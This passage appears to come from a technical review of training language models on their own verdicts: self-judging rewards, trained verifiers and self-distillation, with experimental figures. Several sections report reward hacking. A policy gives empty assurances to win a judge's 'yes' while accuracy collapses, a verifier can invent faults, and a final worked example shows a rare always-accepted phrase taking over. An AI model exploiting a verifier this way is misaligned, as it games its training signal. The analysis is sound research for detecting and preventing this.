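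Replacing the judge with a frozen copy of the same model made little difference. Using frozen judges from other model families changed accuracy less than switching the model being trained did. Rentschler and Roberts take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. The results could also arise if much of the reward depended on format, which most judges can assess.

With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had begun to produce empty assurances, such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer", and to repeat its final answer. In one problem, a customer whose order comes to $15 must reach an $18 minimum for free delivery, so the correct answer is $3 more. The model first gave 12 as its answer, then gave the total as $18, and then wrote "18 − 18 + 12 = 12".

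Averaging the scores of four judges, three of them frozen models from other families, made the reward smoother but did not prevent the collapse. Some ways of presenting a wrong answer evidently raised the probability of "yes" for most of the judges.

Rentschler and Roberts kept accuracy stable by putting the correct answer into the judging prompt for 10 percent of the training problems. With 1 percent, accuracy declined only slightly. Even on these problems, the judge still had to compare the two answers, so the correct answer did not set the reward directly.

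Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's notion of correctness. The size of the updates may also matter. Once the policy has learned to get a "yes" for almost anything, the log-probability of "yes" is near zero for every answer in a group, so the advantages are tiny. A judge that can see the correct answer might give a wrong one a "yes" probability of 0.01, which is a reward of −4.6. Their method doesn't divide the advantages by the standard deviation, so a few such groups could outweigh many ordinary ones. Under both explanations, the reward is no longer fully self-supplied, because training needs the known answers.

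### Knights and Knaves

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how close a model trained only on unlabelled questions can come to one trained with a perfect verifier. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out which from their statements.

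The model wrote eight answers to each puzzle and judged each answer 16 times. In the usual setting, an answer counted as good if at least 60 percent of the verdicts were favourable and as bad if at most 40 percent were. The software discarded the rest and paired good answers with bad ones for DPO. The first round of training used puzzles with two or three people, and the test puzzles had two to eight.

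| Model and training | Before | Own verdicts | Answer key | Share of the key's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, one round | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| Gemma 3 4B, one round | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 4B, easy puzzles, then harder | 31.0% | 44.8% | 53.3% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 12B, one round | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.3% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 16% |

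The Gemma figures in the "own verdicts" column are the best results from four acceptance thresholds, and choosing a threshold by its test score requires an answer key. At the other three thresholds, the 1B model ended below its starting score. The Qwen result shows that the 4B model's 62 percent share is not typical of models that size or larger.

In the two-stage run, the 4B model reached 53.3 percent when it used its own verdicts on the easy puzzles and the answer key on the harder ones, which had four or five people. This matched its score with the key in both stages. With the key first and its own verdicts second, it reached at most 48.0 percent. The model's errors in judging the easy puzzles therefore seem to have done little lasting harm, and most of the loss came from its errors on the harder ones.

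### Whether the judge improves

Qi and colleagues also tested the 4B model's judgment on 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers to training puzzles. Before training, it accepted 26 of the correct answers and 21 of the incorrect ones, which gives a $J$ of 0.10. The standard error is also about 0.10, so the result is compatible with guessing.

A judge this weak can still produce useful training pairs. If these rates hold within each puzzle and the judge either accepts or rejects every answer, a pair with one correct and one wrong answer favors the correct answer with odds of $0.52 \times 0.58$ to $0.42 \times 0.48$, or about 60 percent of the time. Over many pairs, this pushes the model toward correct answers.

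After one round of training, the model accepted 31 of the correct answers and 9 of the incorrect ones. Its $J$ had risen to 0.44, and by the same calculation the correct answer would be preferred in about 88 percent of such pairs. The increase is more than twice its standard error. Of the experiments described here, this one gives the most direct evidence that training on verdicts improves the judge, even though the training did not reward good verdicts. The 1B model's $J$ rose only from 0.02 to 0.14, which could be chance.

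The improvement in solving looks like sharpening. Three rounds of training raised the 4B model's pass@1 from 31.0 to 44.1 percent, while its pass@32 rose only from 78.0 to 78.8.

Qi and colleagues also had the judge explain its objections and the model revise its answer. On 100 training puzzles, one revision by the 4B model corrected 27 wrong answers and made 12 correct ones wrong, raising the number of correct answers from 59 to 74. After training on pairs of rejected originals and accepted revisions, the 12B model reached 52.8 percent, close to its 53.6 percent when trained with the answer key. The comparison favors the model's own verdicts, because the answer key was used only to sort first attempts, not revised answers.

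### Filtering a model's own solutions

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, used a stricter filter on models already trained to reason. Qwen3-4B wrote eight solutions to each of thousands of unlabelled questions and assessed them in three stages. It first predicted the question from the solution alone and checked whether the prediction matched the original. It then checked the solution for factual and logical errors, and finally assessed whether it was complete and correct. A solution had to pass every stage five times out of five to enter the fine-tuning data.

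The table below shows results on two mathematics contests, AIME 2026 and the Harvard-MIT tournament (HMMT), and two sets of expert-level questions, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE).

| Training data for Qwen3-4B | AIME 2026 | HMMT | GPQA Diamond | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 39.3% | 50.8% | 8.5% |
| Its own solutions, not judged | 62.3% | 41.0% | 56.1% | 9.7% |
| Solutions that passed a simple correctness check | 64.7% | 43.7% | – | – |
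| Solutions that passed all three stages | 69.3% | 46.0% | 60.4% | 10.0% |

The 16.7-point gain in mathematics that the abstract reports is the sum of the gains on the two contests. The average gain is 8.4 points. Training on unjudged solutions accounts for 2.4 of those points, and for more than half of the gain on the science questions. Lee and Liang had already removed solutions with unfinished reasoning or no final answer, so part of the improvement from training on unjudged solutions may come from the model learning to finish its answers.

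The filter's contribution to the mathematics scores is also uncertain. Requiring five favourable verdicts at each stage instead of three raised the AIME 2026 score from 61.0 to 69.3 percent, a suspiciously large jump for such a small change. The average gain was 5.0 points with the full filter and 3.8 without it on the four mathematics benchmarks that Lee and Liang used to choose among training checkpoints.

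The evidence that filtering helps is clearer in programming. Training on unjudged programs lowered the model's scores on both test sets, while training on the programs it accepted raised them by about 4 points. The model could therefore tell its better programs from its worse ones to some extent, though this doesn't show that its judgment improved.

Lee and Liang also applied the same three-stage filter while the untrained model was answering test questions, which took up to 168 model calls per problem. The trained models answered with a single call and did better in five of six comparisons, so fine-tuning had given them most of the benefit of the checking.

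### Ease of checking

Verdict rewards do not always work best where checking is easiest. Countdown fits the expected pattern, but Knights and Knaves does not. To check a proposed Knights and Knaves solution, a reader only has to assume that it is true and see whether each statement fits. This takes a few short steps with two or three people, yet Gemma 3 4B judged these puzzles barely better than chance.

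The prompt may be partly responsible. It required the judge to check whether the explanation used valid logic and considered every case, so a correct solution with an incomplete explanation could fail. The Countdown prompt showed only the final expression. When Qi and colleagues tried several prompts with Gemma 3 27B on 60 questions, its verdicts were 68 percent accurate with the prompt written for these puzzles and 90 percent accurate with the best general-purpose prompt. The 4B model did not exceed 60 percent with any prompt.

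More accurate verdicts did not always lead to larger gains either. The 4B model's verdicts were 81 to 89 percent accurate on MATH problems, compared with 53 to 60 percent on the puzzles. Training on its own verdicts about general reasoning questions raised its MATH-500 score by only 1.6 points, while one round of training on the puzzles raised its puzzle score by 9.7 points.

The model solves about 76 percent of MATH problems, so it could judge its answers with that accuracy by accepting all of them, which makes its verdicts less impressive than they look. It also had less room to improve on MATH. In the puzzle run, the model was trained and tested on the same kind of problem, whereas the general questions included proofs and other tasks without a checkable answer. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model judged these poorly, but they had no answer key to confirm it.

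### Tasks without a single correct answer

Self-judgment would be most useful for open-ended work, but its errors are also hardest to notice there. *Reward Engine* (2026) gives the example of a weekly report that states a completion rate of 92 percent when the rate in the source data is 78 percent. A judge that rates the report as a whole may approve it because it is well presented.

When a model judges its own solutions, asking it a more specific question can make its verdict a better reward. Rentschler and Roberts trained a model on mathematics problems that came with the correct answer, then tested it on problems that came with a random one. When the model was rewarded for matching the answer key, or for a "yes" from the judge to "Is the answer correct?", it tended to justify whatever answer it received. When the judge was instead asked whether the solution led logically from the question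 to an answer, the model solved over 80 percent of the test problems despite the false answers.

Another experiment combined an ordinary answer-key reward with verdicts on whether an answer relied only on a supplied text. Compared with using the answer key alone, this raised accuracy on texts that contradict common knowledge from 61.8 to 70.4 percent. Average accuracy on ordinary reading questions fell from 62.1 to 57.0 percent, and accuracy on one of the eight datasets fell by half.

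Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, have the model judge stories and summaries through a game called SpyRL. Five copies of the model write from the same source, but one, the spy, gets a version with 20 percent of the text missing. All five then read the results and vote on which copy was the spy. The software has a record of which copy was the spy, so it can reward correct votes exactly. Copies lose reward when they receive votes.

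Suppose the spy gets three votes, one of the other writers gets two, and the remaining three get none. With both of the formula's weights set to 1, the spy gets a reward of −2.5, the writer with two votes gets −0.875, and the others get +1.125 each. The rewards sum to zero. A writer who had the full text can still get a negative reward if what it writes looks poorly informed.

The game trains the judge on a question with a known answer, but the writers' reward still comes from the model's own opinions. That reward helps only if texts that look like the spy's are also worse in general. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-4o gave lower rankings to texts with more votes. However, they pooled the spies, who had worse material to work from, with the other writers. The result doesn't show how well the votes separate good texts from bad ones when the writers have the same information, which the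 policy needs to improve at the original task.

Outside judges nevertheless preferred the trained models' writing. Ten doctoral students ranked stories without knowing which model had written them, and favored the trained Qwen3-4B over the untrained one 80 percent of the time on one set of prompts and 85 percent on another. GPT-4o's judgments were similar on the first set.

Wang and colleagues also compared SpyRL with training on scores from an outside judge that followed a list of criteria. In pairwise comparisons, GPT-4o chose SpyRL's stories 56 to 59 percent of the time when the training scores came from Qwen3.5-27B, and 48 to 49 percent when they came from GPT-4o. The second comparison may be unfair to SpyRL because GPT-4o was evaluating stories from a model trained on its own scores.

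The effect of training depended on the kind of text in the game. Training on stories slightly improved summaries, and training on summaries improved stories. When the model was trained on mathematics, GPT-4o chose its stories over the untrained model's only 41 percent of the time, and its summaries only 42 to 46 percent of the time.

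## Teaching a model to verify, and showing it the answer

A reward based on the model's own verdicts is only as good as its judgment, which is often poor. Before training, Gemma 3 4B was barely better than chance at judging its own puzzle solutions. To address this, researchers have either trained the model to judge while it learns to answer, or let the judging copy of the model see information that the answering copy doesn't, such as a reference solution or an error message. Most of these methods use an outside check during training, in the hope that the model can later manage without it.

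### Learning to judge from an answer key

An answer key can grade a model's verdicts on solutions as well as the solutions themselves. If the key shows that a solution is wrong, a model that calls it wrong earns a reward. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, use this to train a model to solve and verify at the same time. In their method, RISE, the model makes eight attempts at each mathematics problem in a batch and then judges a sample of those attempts. A program scores the solutions and the verdicts with the same key, and both sets of scores go into one update of the model.

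They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 8,523 problems and compared them with models trained only to solve. Solving improved by 0.4 to 1.2 points on average. Judging seemed to improve far more, from 26.8 to 74.5 percent accuracy for the 1.5B model and from 46.6 to 69.2 percent for the 7B model.

Much of that improvement comes from a change in how often the models reject answers. The 7B model trained only to solve got 41.7 percent of problems right and judged answers with 46.6 percent accuracy, about what it would have scored by approving everything. The 1.5B model trained with RISE solved 24.4 percent, so it could have scored up to 75.6 percent by rejecting everything, slightly above its actual score. The 7B model's results are better but vary by benchmark.

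| Benchmark | Solved by the 7B RISE model | Best score from always giving the same verdict | Its judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 74.8% | 74.8% | 83.8% |
| AMC 2023 | 55.9% | 55.9% | 72.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 36.7% | up to 63.3% | 65.9% |
| Minerva Math | 34.6% | up to 65.4% | 48.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.5% | up to 87.5% | 75.0% |

("Up to" applies because the judge had to give answers in the wrong format a separate score.)

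A voting test gives better evidence that the 7B model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Weighting a vote among four answers to the same problem by the model's verdicts raised accuracy by 1.9 points over an unweighted vote, compared with 0.2 points for the 3B model. Liu and colleagues suggest that a trained judge could replace the answer key on unlabelled problems, but leave that experiment to future work.

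They also found that the judge has to be trained on the model's current answers. When it was trained on solutions collected in advance from another policy, the model solved problems about as well but judged solutions much less accurately.

### Reading a verdict from one token

RISE needs a second round of text generation for the verdicts. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, avoid this by reading the verdict from the probability of a single token. They choose a special token that the model never normally uses and measure the probability the model gives it immediately after the end of an answer. The score is

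$$r_s = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(z \mid x,y) - c\big],$$

where $z$ is the unused token and $c$ is the average log-probability that the untrained model gives it. For Qwen2.5-7B, $c = -23$ and $\beta = 0.1$. Training adds a penalty for the squared difference between $r_s$ and the answer key's reward. A correct answer should therefore raise the log-probability to −13, which makes the score 1, and an incorrect one should leave it at −23, which makes the score 0. Even after a correct answer the token has a probability of only about two in a million, so the model almost never writes it.

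The formula uses the same result as the analysis of majority voting, applied here to verdicts. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each old probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If the verdict token is rare enough, rescaling changes almost nothing, and solving for $r$ gives the score above. The token must therefore be unused. For the chosen token, $e^{-23} \times e^{10} = e^{-13}$, which is negligible. An ordinary word can have a probability close to $e^{-9}$, which makes the product about 2.7, so the approximation fails.

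Yang and colleagues score a judge by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct answers and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores zero. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 79.6 percent with LaSeR and 49.2 percent with ordinary GRPO. A harmonic mean never exceeds an ordinary average, so 79.6 percent implies a Youden's index of at least 0.59. However, the index is pooled over questions, so some of it may come from recognising hard questions rather than wrong answers. The method of obtaining verdicts also differed, because the GRPO model was prompted for them.

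Solving accuracy improved only slightly, from 41.8 to 42.7 percent. In the later part of training, the model's own score contributed a tenth of each advantage, and the answer key contributed the rest. Without the model's own score, solving accuracy was 41.1 percent, so learning to judge did not by itself help this model solve problems.

At test time the model can score an answer without the key, using one extra token. The researchers did not try training on its scores alone, and a test on general reasoning questions suggests that this could fail outside mathematics. On those questions, judging accuracy was only 65 to 70 percent, and including the model's scores in the advantages lowered performance, so the researchers left them out.

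### Judging first, then solving

In *JudgeRLVR*, Duo, Li and colleagues (2026) train a model first to judge solutions and then to solve problems. They started with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which they had fine-tuned on worked reasoning, and a set of 113,000 mathematics problems with answers. For 145 steps the model only judged solutions, some its own and some written by another model. For the next 105 steps it only solved problems. Each problem in the judging stage had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so the model could not earn reward merely by recognising hard problems.

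Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 79.8 percent, compared with 76.1 percent after 250 steps of ordinary RLVR. The answers were also 37 percent shorter, with an average of 14,800 tokens instead of 23,400. The 42 percent reduction in the paper's abstract is the average of the reductions on the separate benchmarks.

Duo and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that a model must be able to judge answers before it can generate them efficiently. They never report how well the model judges, and the order of training made little difference in mathematics. Mixing judging and solving in the first stage gave 79.7 percent accuracy, with answers only slightly longer than under sequential training. The order mattered more in other subjects, where mixed training averaged 75.0 percent and sequential training 78.1 percent.

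Training only on judging raised mathematics accuracy from 74.0 to 75.9 percent, almost as much as ordinary training did. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* also reports that practice at judging improves solving. Both stages relied on the answer key, and the researchers did not test the trained judge as a source of reward.

### Labels from a vote

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge without any answer key. The judge learns from majority voting and removes some of the vote's mistakes.

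The model writes 32 solutions to each problem, and the most common answer becomes the provisional key. The same model then judges up to eight of the solutions with that answer. If at least half of the verdicts are unfavorable, the software discards the problem. Otherwise it uses the key to train the model to solve the problem, and also trains it to judge solutions. In the judging task, solutions with the majority answer count as correct and a solution with the rarest answer counts as incorrect. When the model rejects a solution, it also practises revising that solution.

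A judge trained on labels like these might simply learn to predict the vote. It would then approve every wrong majority answer and be useless as a filter. Pan and colleagues measured this for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The judge caught about 22 percent of incorrect solutions at the start and nearly 50 percent by the end, while wrongly rejecting about 5 percent of correct ones throughout. Its Youden's index therefore rose from about 0.17 to about 0.45, so it had learned to do more than repeat the vote.

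The filter compares problems with each other, so a judge that only recognises hard problems is useful here, although it would be useless as a GRPO reward. The accuracy of the provisional key for the remaining problems rose from 75 to 88 percent. With majority voting alone, it stayed near 70 percent.

On four benchmarks, the models' first attempts were 2.7 to 3.8 points more accurate than those of models trained with TTRL, the majority-vote method. When the models could judge and revise their answers, the advantage grew to between 4.7 and 5.9 points. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at judging answers on MATH-500 rose from 54.0 to 86.5 percent, about 10 points better than if it had approved every answer. On AIME 2024 its judging accuracy reached 58.8 percent, but it solved only 14.6 percent of the problems, so rejecting every answer would have been correct about 85 percent of the time.

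The judge had to learn along with the policy. Qwen3-1.7B-Base scored 69.0 percent on MATH-500 with the full method but 64.6 percent with a frozen judge, no better than with majority voting alone. Balancing the two kinds of label also seems to matter. When the researchers combined majority voting with an existing method that did not balance them, the judge ended up rejecting nearly everything, and solving accuracy then collapsed. That method also used a different training algorithm, so the imbalance may not be the only cause.

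CoVerRL is the only method described here that trains a judge without an outside check at any point. But its runs made only two passes over the MATH training problems, and Shafayat and colleagues saw majority-vote training on MATH collapse only after more than two passes. It is therefore unknown whether CoVerRL's filter prevents collapse or how long it would delay it.

### Human grades for proofs

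A proof has no final answer to check against an answer key, and a correct result can follow from a faulty argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore used human grades to train a verifier. They collected 17,503 competition problems that require proofs, generated proofs with an earlier DeepSeek model, and had mathematicians score a sample of the proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained the verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score, with a reward of 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

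A verifier can earn that reward by predicting a low score correctly while inventing the faults that supposedly justify it. The mathematicians therefore also graded the verifier's reports, and the researchers used those grades to train a meta-verifier to check whether the reported faults were real. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score raised the average quality of the reports, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the verifier's proof scores less accurate.

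The proof-writing model also had to assess its own work. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. The new reward gave a weight of 0.76 to the proof's score and 0.24 to the honesty of its self-assessment. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model says it is worthless and nothing if the model claims it is perfect. A complete proof that the model recognises as complete earns 1.

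As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new training data. The researchers had the verifier examine each proof many times and had the meta-verifier check the faults it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported faults, the proof received a 1. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human grading entirely. The researchers say the labels agreed well with expert judgment but give no figure.

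The final model wrote and checked its own proofs in a search that began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 assessments of each. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. This is the strongest evidence here that a model can keep training without the outside check it started with. But the model never fully supplied its own reward, because the standard of correctness came from the mathematicians' grades.

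### Rescoring an attempt with the answer in view

Training a judge takes many labelled examples. The alternative is to make each judgment easier by first showing the model useful information. On-policy self-distillation does this with two copies of the same model, a student that sees only the question and a teacher that also sees this privileged information. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). One step works as follows.

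1. The student writes an answer $y$ to a question $x$.
2. The environment returns feedback $f$. This can be an error message, a failed test, or a correct answer from the same group of attempts.
3. The software puts $f$ into the teacher's prompt and runs the teacher over the student's existing answer. The teacher writes nothing new. It only computes how probable each possible token would have been at each position.
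4. The optimiser moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The update is a policy gradient in which every possible next token $v$ at position $t$ has its own advantage,

$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the answer up to that point. GRPO, by contrast, gives every token of an answer the same advantage.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a Python function that returns all the numbers from 1 to $n$. Qwen3-8B writes `range(1, n + 1)`, and the feedback is that $n$ should not be included. Suppose the student gives the plus sign a probability of 0.9 and the teacher gives it 0.1. The plus sign's advantage is then $\log(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.2$. If the probability of a closing bracket in that position rises from 0.08 to 0.85, the bracket's advantage is about +2.4. Most other tokens have advantages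 near zero, so the update mainly affects the mistake.

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench. Accuracy rose from 27.9 percent to 48.8 percent with SDPO and 41.2 percent with GRPO, and SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. The final score includes the tests used in training, so it measures how well the model learned these problems, not how well it would do on new ones. This doesn't affect the comparison with GRPO, but the paper's comparison with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5 percent, is uneven as a result.

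SDPO still did better than GRPO when the researchers averaged its advantages over each answer, which gave every token in an answer the same value, as GRPO does. The feedback therefore helped even without token-level detail, and the detail helped further.

SDPO can also learn when every attempt fails, because the error messages differ even when all the rewards are zero. On LiveCodeBench problems where the untrained model found a solution in fewer than 3 percent of 64-attempt sets, training on the error messages needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to find one.

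In a related approach, *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the model write a second attempt after seeing a critique, then trains it to produce the improved answer on its first try. Hübotter and colleagues tested a simpler version, fine-tuning the student on the teacher's successful answers. The student reached 42.7 percent, well below SDPO, and the method required twice as much generation.

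### Why the model must understand the feedback

Unlike training with an answer key, self-distillation relies on the policy's own judgment, even though the information comes from outside. The environment supplies an error message, but the model has to turn it into a score for each token, so even an accurate message can produce no training signal or a wrong one. If the model ignores the message, the teacher's probabilities equal the student's, every advantage is zero and nothing changes. If it misreads the message and blames a correct line, training makes that line less likely.

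The model only has to judge its answers better after seeing the feedback than it does unaided. The failed pre-registered test on AIME problems examined an assumption behind this kind of training, that a base model recognises good reasoning better than it produces it.

Results for models of different sizes fit this account. SDPO's advantage over GRPO was large for the bigger Qwen3 models and small for the smaller ones. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, SDPO did worse than GRPO. A mixture of nine parts GRPO to one part SDPO did much better than SDPO alone for Qwen3-0.6B, but for larger models the mixture did slightly worse. Larger models differ from smaller ones in more than their ability to use feedback, so these results don't isolate the effect of that ability.

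The researchers also measured how well the untrained teacher could solve the programming problems with each kind of feedback.

| What the teacher sees | Teacher's accuracy before training | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Error messages and test results | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct attempt by the student, if there is one | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |

The weakest teacher produced the weakest student, but the teacher's accuracy doesn't fully explain the student's. Showing the teacher error messages as well as a correct attempt barely helped it solve problems, yet raised the student's final accuracy by almost 6 points. One reason may be that error messages are available even for problems that no attempt has solved.

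The student can also outperform the teacher it started with, partly because the teacher improves as the shared model does. But training suffers if the teacher changes too quickly. When the teacher used the student's current parameters, accuracy peaked at 36.1 percent and training eventually diverged. Accuracy reached about 50 percent with teachers that followed the student slowly, and 48.8 percent with a frozen one.

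Even a model that understands the feedback is not guaranteed to improve. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that self-distillation updates can fail to raise the average reward and can settle on a policy worse than the best available. The student copies what the teacher would probably write, which is not always what would earn the most reward.

### Letting the reward set the direction

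Giving the teacher the answer can also harm the student's training. If the teacher is given the answer to a problem, say 204, it may assign a high probability to writing "204" before any calculation supports it. A student trained to match these probabilities learns to state answers it has no way of deriving.

*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduced RLSD, a method that addresses this leakage. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) attributes the leak to training the student to match a teacher that has privileged information the student lacks, a gap that training can never fully close. RLSD therefore uses the teacher only to set the size of each update and lets the verifiable reward determine its direction.

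If an answer is wrong, for example, the teacher can concentrate the penalty on the tokens that seem most responsible, but it can't turn the penalty into a reward. A model that misreads the feedback may penalize the wrong tokens, which is less harmful than learning to favor a wrong answer. But the method depends on the reward again, so when all attempts fail and GRPO's advantages are zero, the teacher has nothing to scale, whereas SDPO can still learn from the error messages.

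### Training a critic that has seen the solution

Privileged information can also improve the judge instead of the solver. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) observe that a model often can't find the flaw in its own solution unless it can compare that solution with a correct one. They show the reference solution to one copy of the model and train another copy, which doesn't see it, to produce the same criticism. They also reward the second copy for correct verdicts. After training, it works without reference solutions.

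In a test of this verifier, Qwen3-8B wrote solutions to mathematics problems and revised them in response to the verifier's criticism, until the verifier accepted the solution or 20 rounds had passed. On problems that the model originally solved less than a fifth of the time, final accuracy was 27.4 percent with the trained verifier and 20.6 percent with an untrained one. On problems that it had failed in all 32 attempts, accuracy reached 5.5 percent. Qwen3-32B, a model four times as large, scored 17.8 and 2.7 percent on the two sets without a verifier.

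Training on verdicts alone helped only a little, and fine-tuning on criticisms written by the copy that had the reference did not help. Better verdicts accounted for only part of the benefit. When the researchers replaced all verdicts with correct ones, so that only the criticism differed, the trained verifier's criticism still led to scores 3.2 points higher than the untrained verifier's on the easier of the two sets.

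The paper's most striking result is on science questions that the model had always failed. Accuracy was 1.5 percent without a verifier, 2.1 percent with an untrained verifier, and 21.0 percent with the trained one. This gain may be weaker evidence than it appears, because Nicolicioiu and colleagues describe the benchmark, SciKnowEval, as multiple choice. If these questions had four options, random guessing would score 25 percent. The model started far below that because the researchers had selected questions on which it kept choosing wrong options, so any verifier that made it change its answer often enough would have helped. On the easier science questions, accuracy rose from 11.5 to 42.4 percent, which guessing among four options would not explain.

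Wu and Raghunathan then trained the solver inside the loop, keeping the verifier frozen and using the answer key to reward the final solution. The solver had already stopped improving under ordinary RLVR. The accuracy of its first attempts, made before any criticism, rose from 36.7 to 47.7 percent on the easier mathematics set and from 10.7 to 14.7 percent on the harder one, while the same amount of extra RLVR brought no gain.

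Most of this improvement did not depend on the trained verifier. With both sets combined, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7 to 31.2 percent with the trained verifier and to 29.8 percent when the model simply criticised itself. The trained verifier mattered more after 20 rounds of revision, when the score was 43.3 percent with it and 39.4 percent without it. Both versions still used the answer key as the reward, so the experiment shows that a model's own criticism can help it learn from an outside reward, but doesn't show that this criticism can replace one.

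### A narrower range of answers

When the privileged information is a correct answer, self-distillation can make the model's answers less varied. Nicolicioiu and colleagues explain that the correct answer in the teacher's prompt usually comes from the student's own attempts, so it usually follows the student's most common method. The teacher then gives higher probabilities to attempts that resemble this answer than to correct attempts that use an unusual method.

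They derive the policy that this training would converge to if the teacher stayed fixed. It depends on a score for each answer,

$$s(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y^+}\big[\log \pi_0(y \mid x, y^+) - \log \pi_0(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $y^+$ is a correct answer shown to the teacher. The score measures how much more likely $y$ becomes, on average, once the model has seen $y^+$. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the final policy multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{s(y)/(1+\beta)}$ and rescales the results. In the corresponding formula for ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward takes the place of the score. All correct answers have the same reward, so their relative probabilities stay the same.

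Suppose a model solves a problem by method A with probability 0.4 and by method B with probability 0.1, and otherwise fails. Four-fifths of the correct answers shown to the teacher then use method A. Suppose also that the teacher's probabilities of using A and B are 0.8 and 0.05 when it is shown method A, and 0.3 and 0.5 when it is shown method B. With no KL penalty, the formula gives method A a final probability of 0.73 and method B one of 0.09. Accuracy rises from 50 to 82 percent, but the model uses method B less often than before. In theory, ordinary reinforcement learning that reached the same accuracy would have raised method B's probability to 0.16.

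Earlier experiments showed that GRPO also loses some rare solutions in practice, so the question is whether self-distillation loses more. On science questions, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that self-distillation gave higher pass@1 but lower pass@16.

| Model and training | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B, GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
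| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

These figures compare two training methods, but *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, wrongly presents a similar pair from the same experiment as a fall in pass@16 during training. Pass@16 is a weak measure on multiple-choice questions, because random guessing among four options produces at least one right answer in 16 tries 99 percent of the time. Some of GRPO's advantage may therefore come from less consistent guessing.

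A path-finding task gives clearer evidence because lucky guesses are unlikely. Qwen3-1.7B had to find one of several routes through a graph, some shorter than others. Self-distilled models did well on ordinary graphs but used the smallest variety of routes. They failed almost completely on graphs where a missing connection blocked some routes. Showing the teacher more varied correct answers, written by other models, did not restore the variety.

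Nicolicioiu and colleagues did not test error messages, which are about the student's own attempt and may not pull the student towards one common method. Training the critic instead of the solver may also avoid the problem. In Wu and Raghunathan's revision loop, pass@k generally rose over the first ten rounds, but for large $k$ it eventually declined.

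## Verifier errors that training learns to exploit

A verifier that beats chance before training can fail during it, because training changes the answers the verifier judges. Youden's index, $J$, is an average over the policy's current answers. If the verifier wrongly accepts one kind of answer, training makes that kind more common and the false positive rate rises. $J$ can then fall below zero even though the verifier hasn't changed.

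A policy can't learn to exploit random errors, such as the flipped rewards in the experiments of Rad and colleagues. The verifier accepts every wrong answer with the same probability, so the policy gains nothing by swapping one wrong answer for another. A systematic error depends on some feature of the question or the answer, such as its format, its length or a particular phrase. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) point out in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* that a policy can learn to trigger or avoid such errors.

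### How a rare error takes over

Suppose 30 percent of a policy's answers are correct, 69 percent are ordinary wrong answers, and 1 percent are wrong answers containing a phrase that the verifier always accepts. The verifier also accepts 80 percent of the correct answers and 10 percent of the ordinary wrong ones. Its TPR is 0.8, its FPR is $(0.69 \times 0.1 + 0.01 \times 1)/0.70 \approx 0.11$, and its $J$ is about 0.69, more than twice what Gemma 3 27B achieved on its own trivia answers.

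With a KL penalty of weight 1, the update formula from the analysis of majority voting gives factors before rescaling of $e^{0.8} \approx 2.23$ for correct answers, $e^{0.1} \approx 1.11$ for ordinary wrong ones and $e^{1} \approx 2.72$ for those with the phrase.

| Full updates | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Wrong, with the phrase | $J$ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 69% | 1% | 0.69 | 0.32 |
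| 3 | 74% | 21% | 5% | 0.54 | 0.66 |
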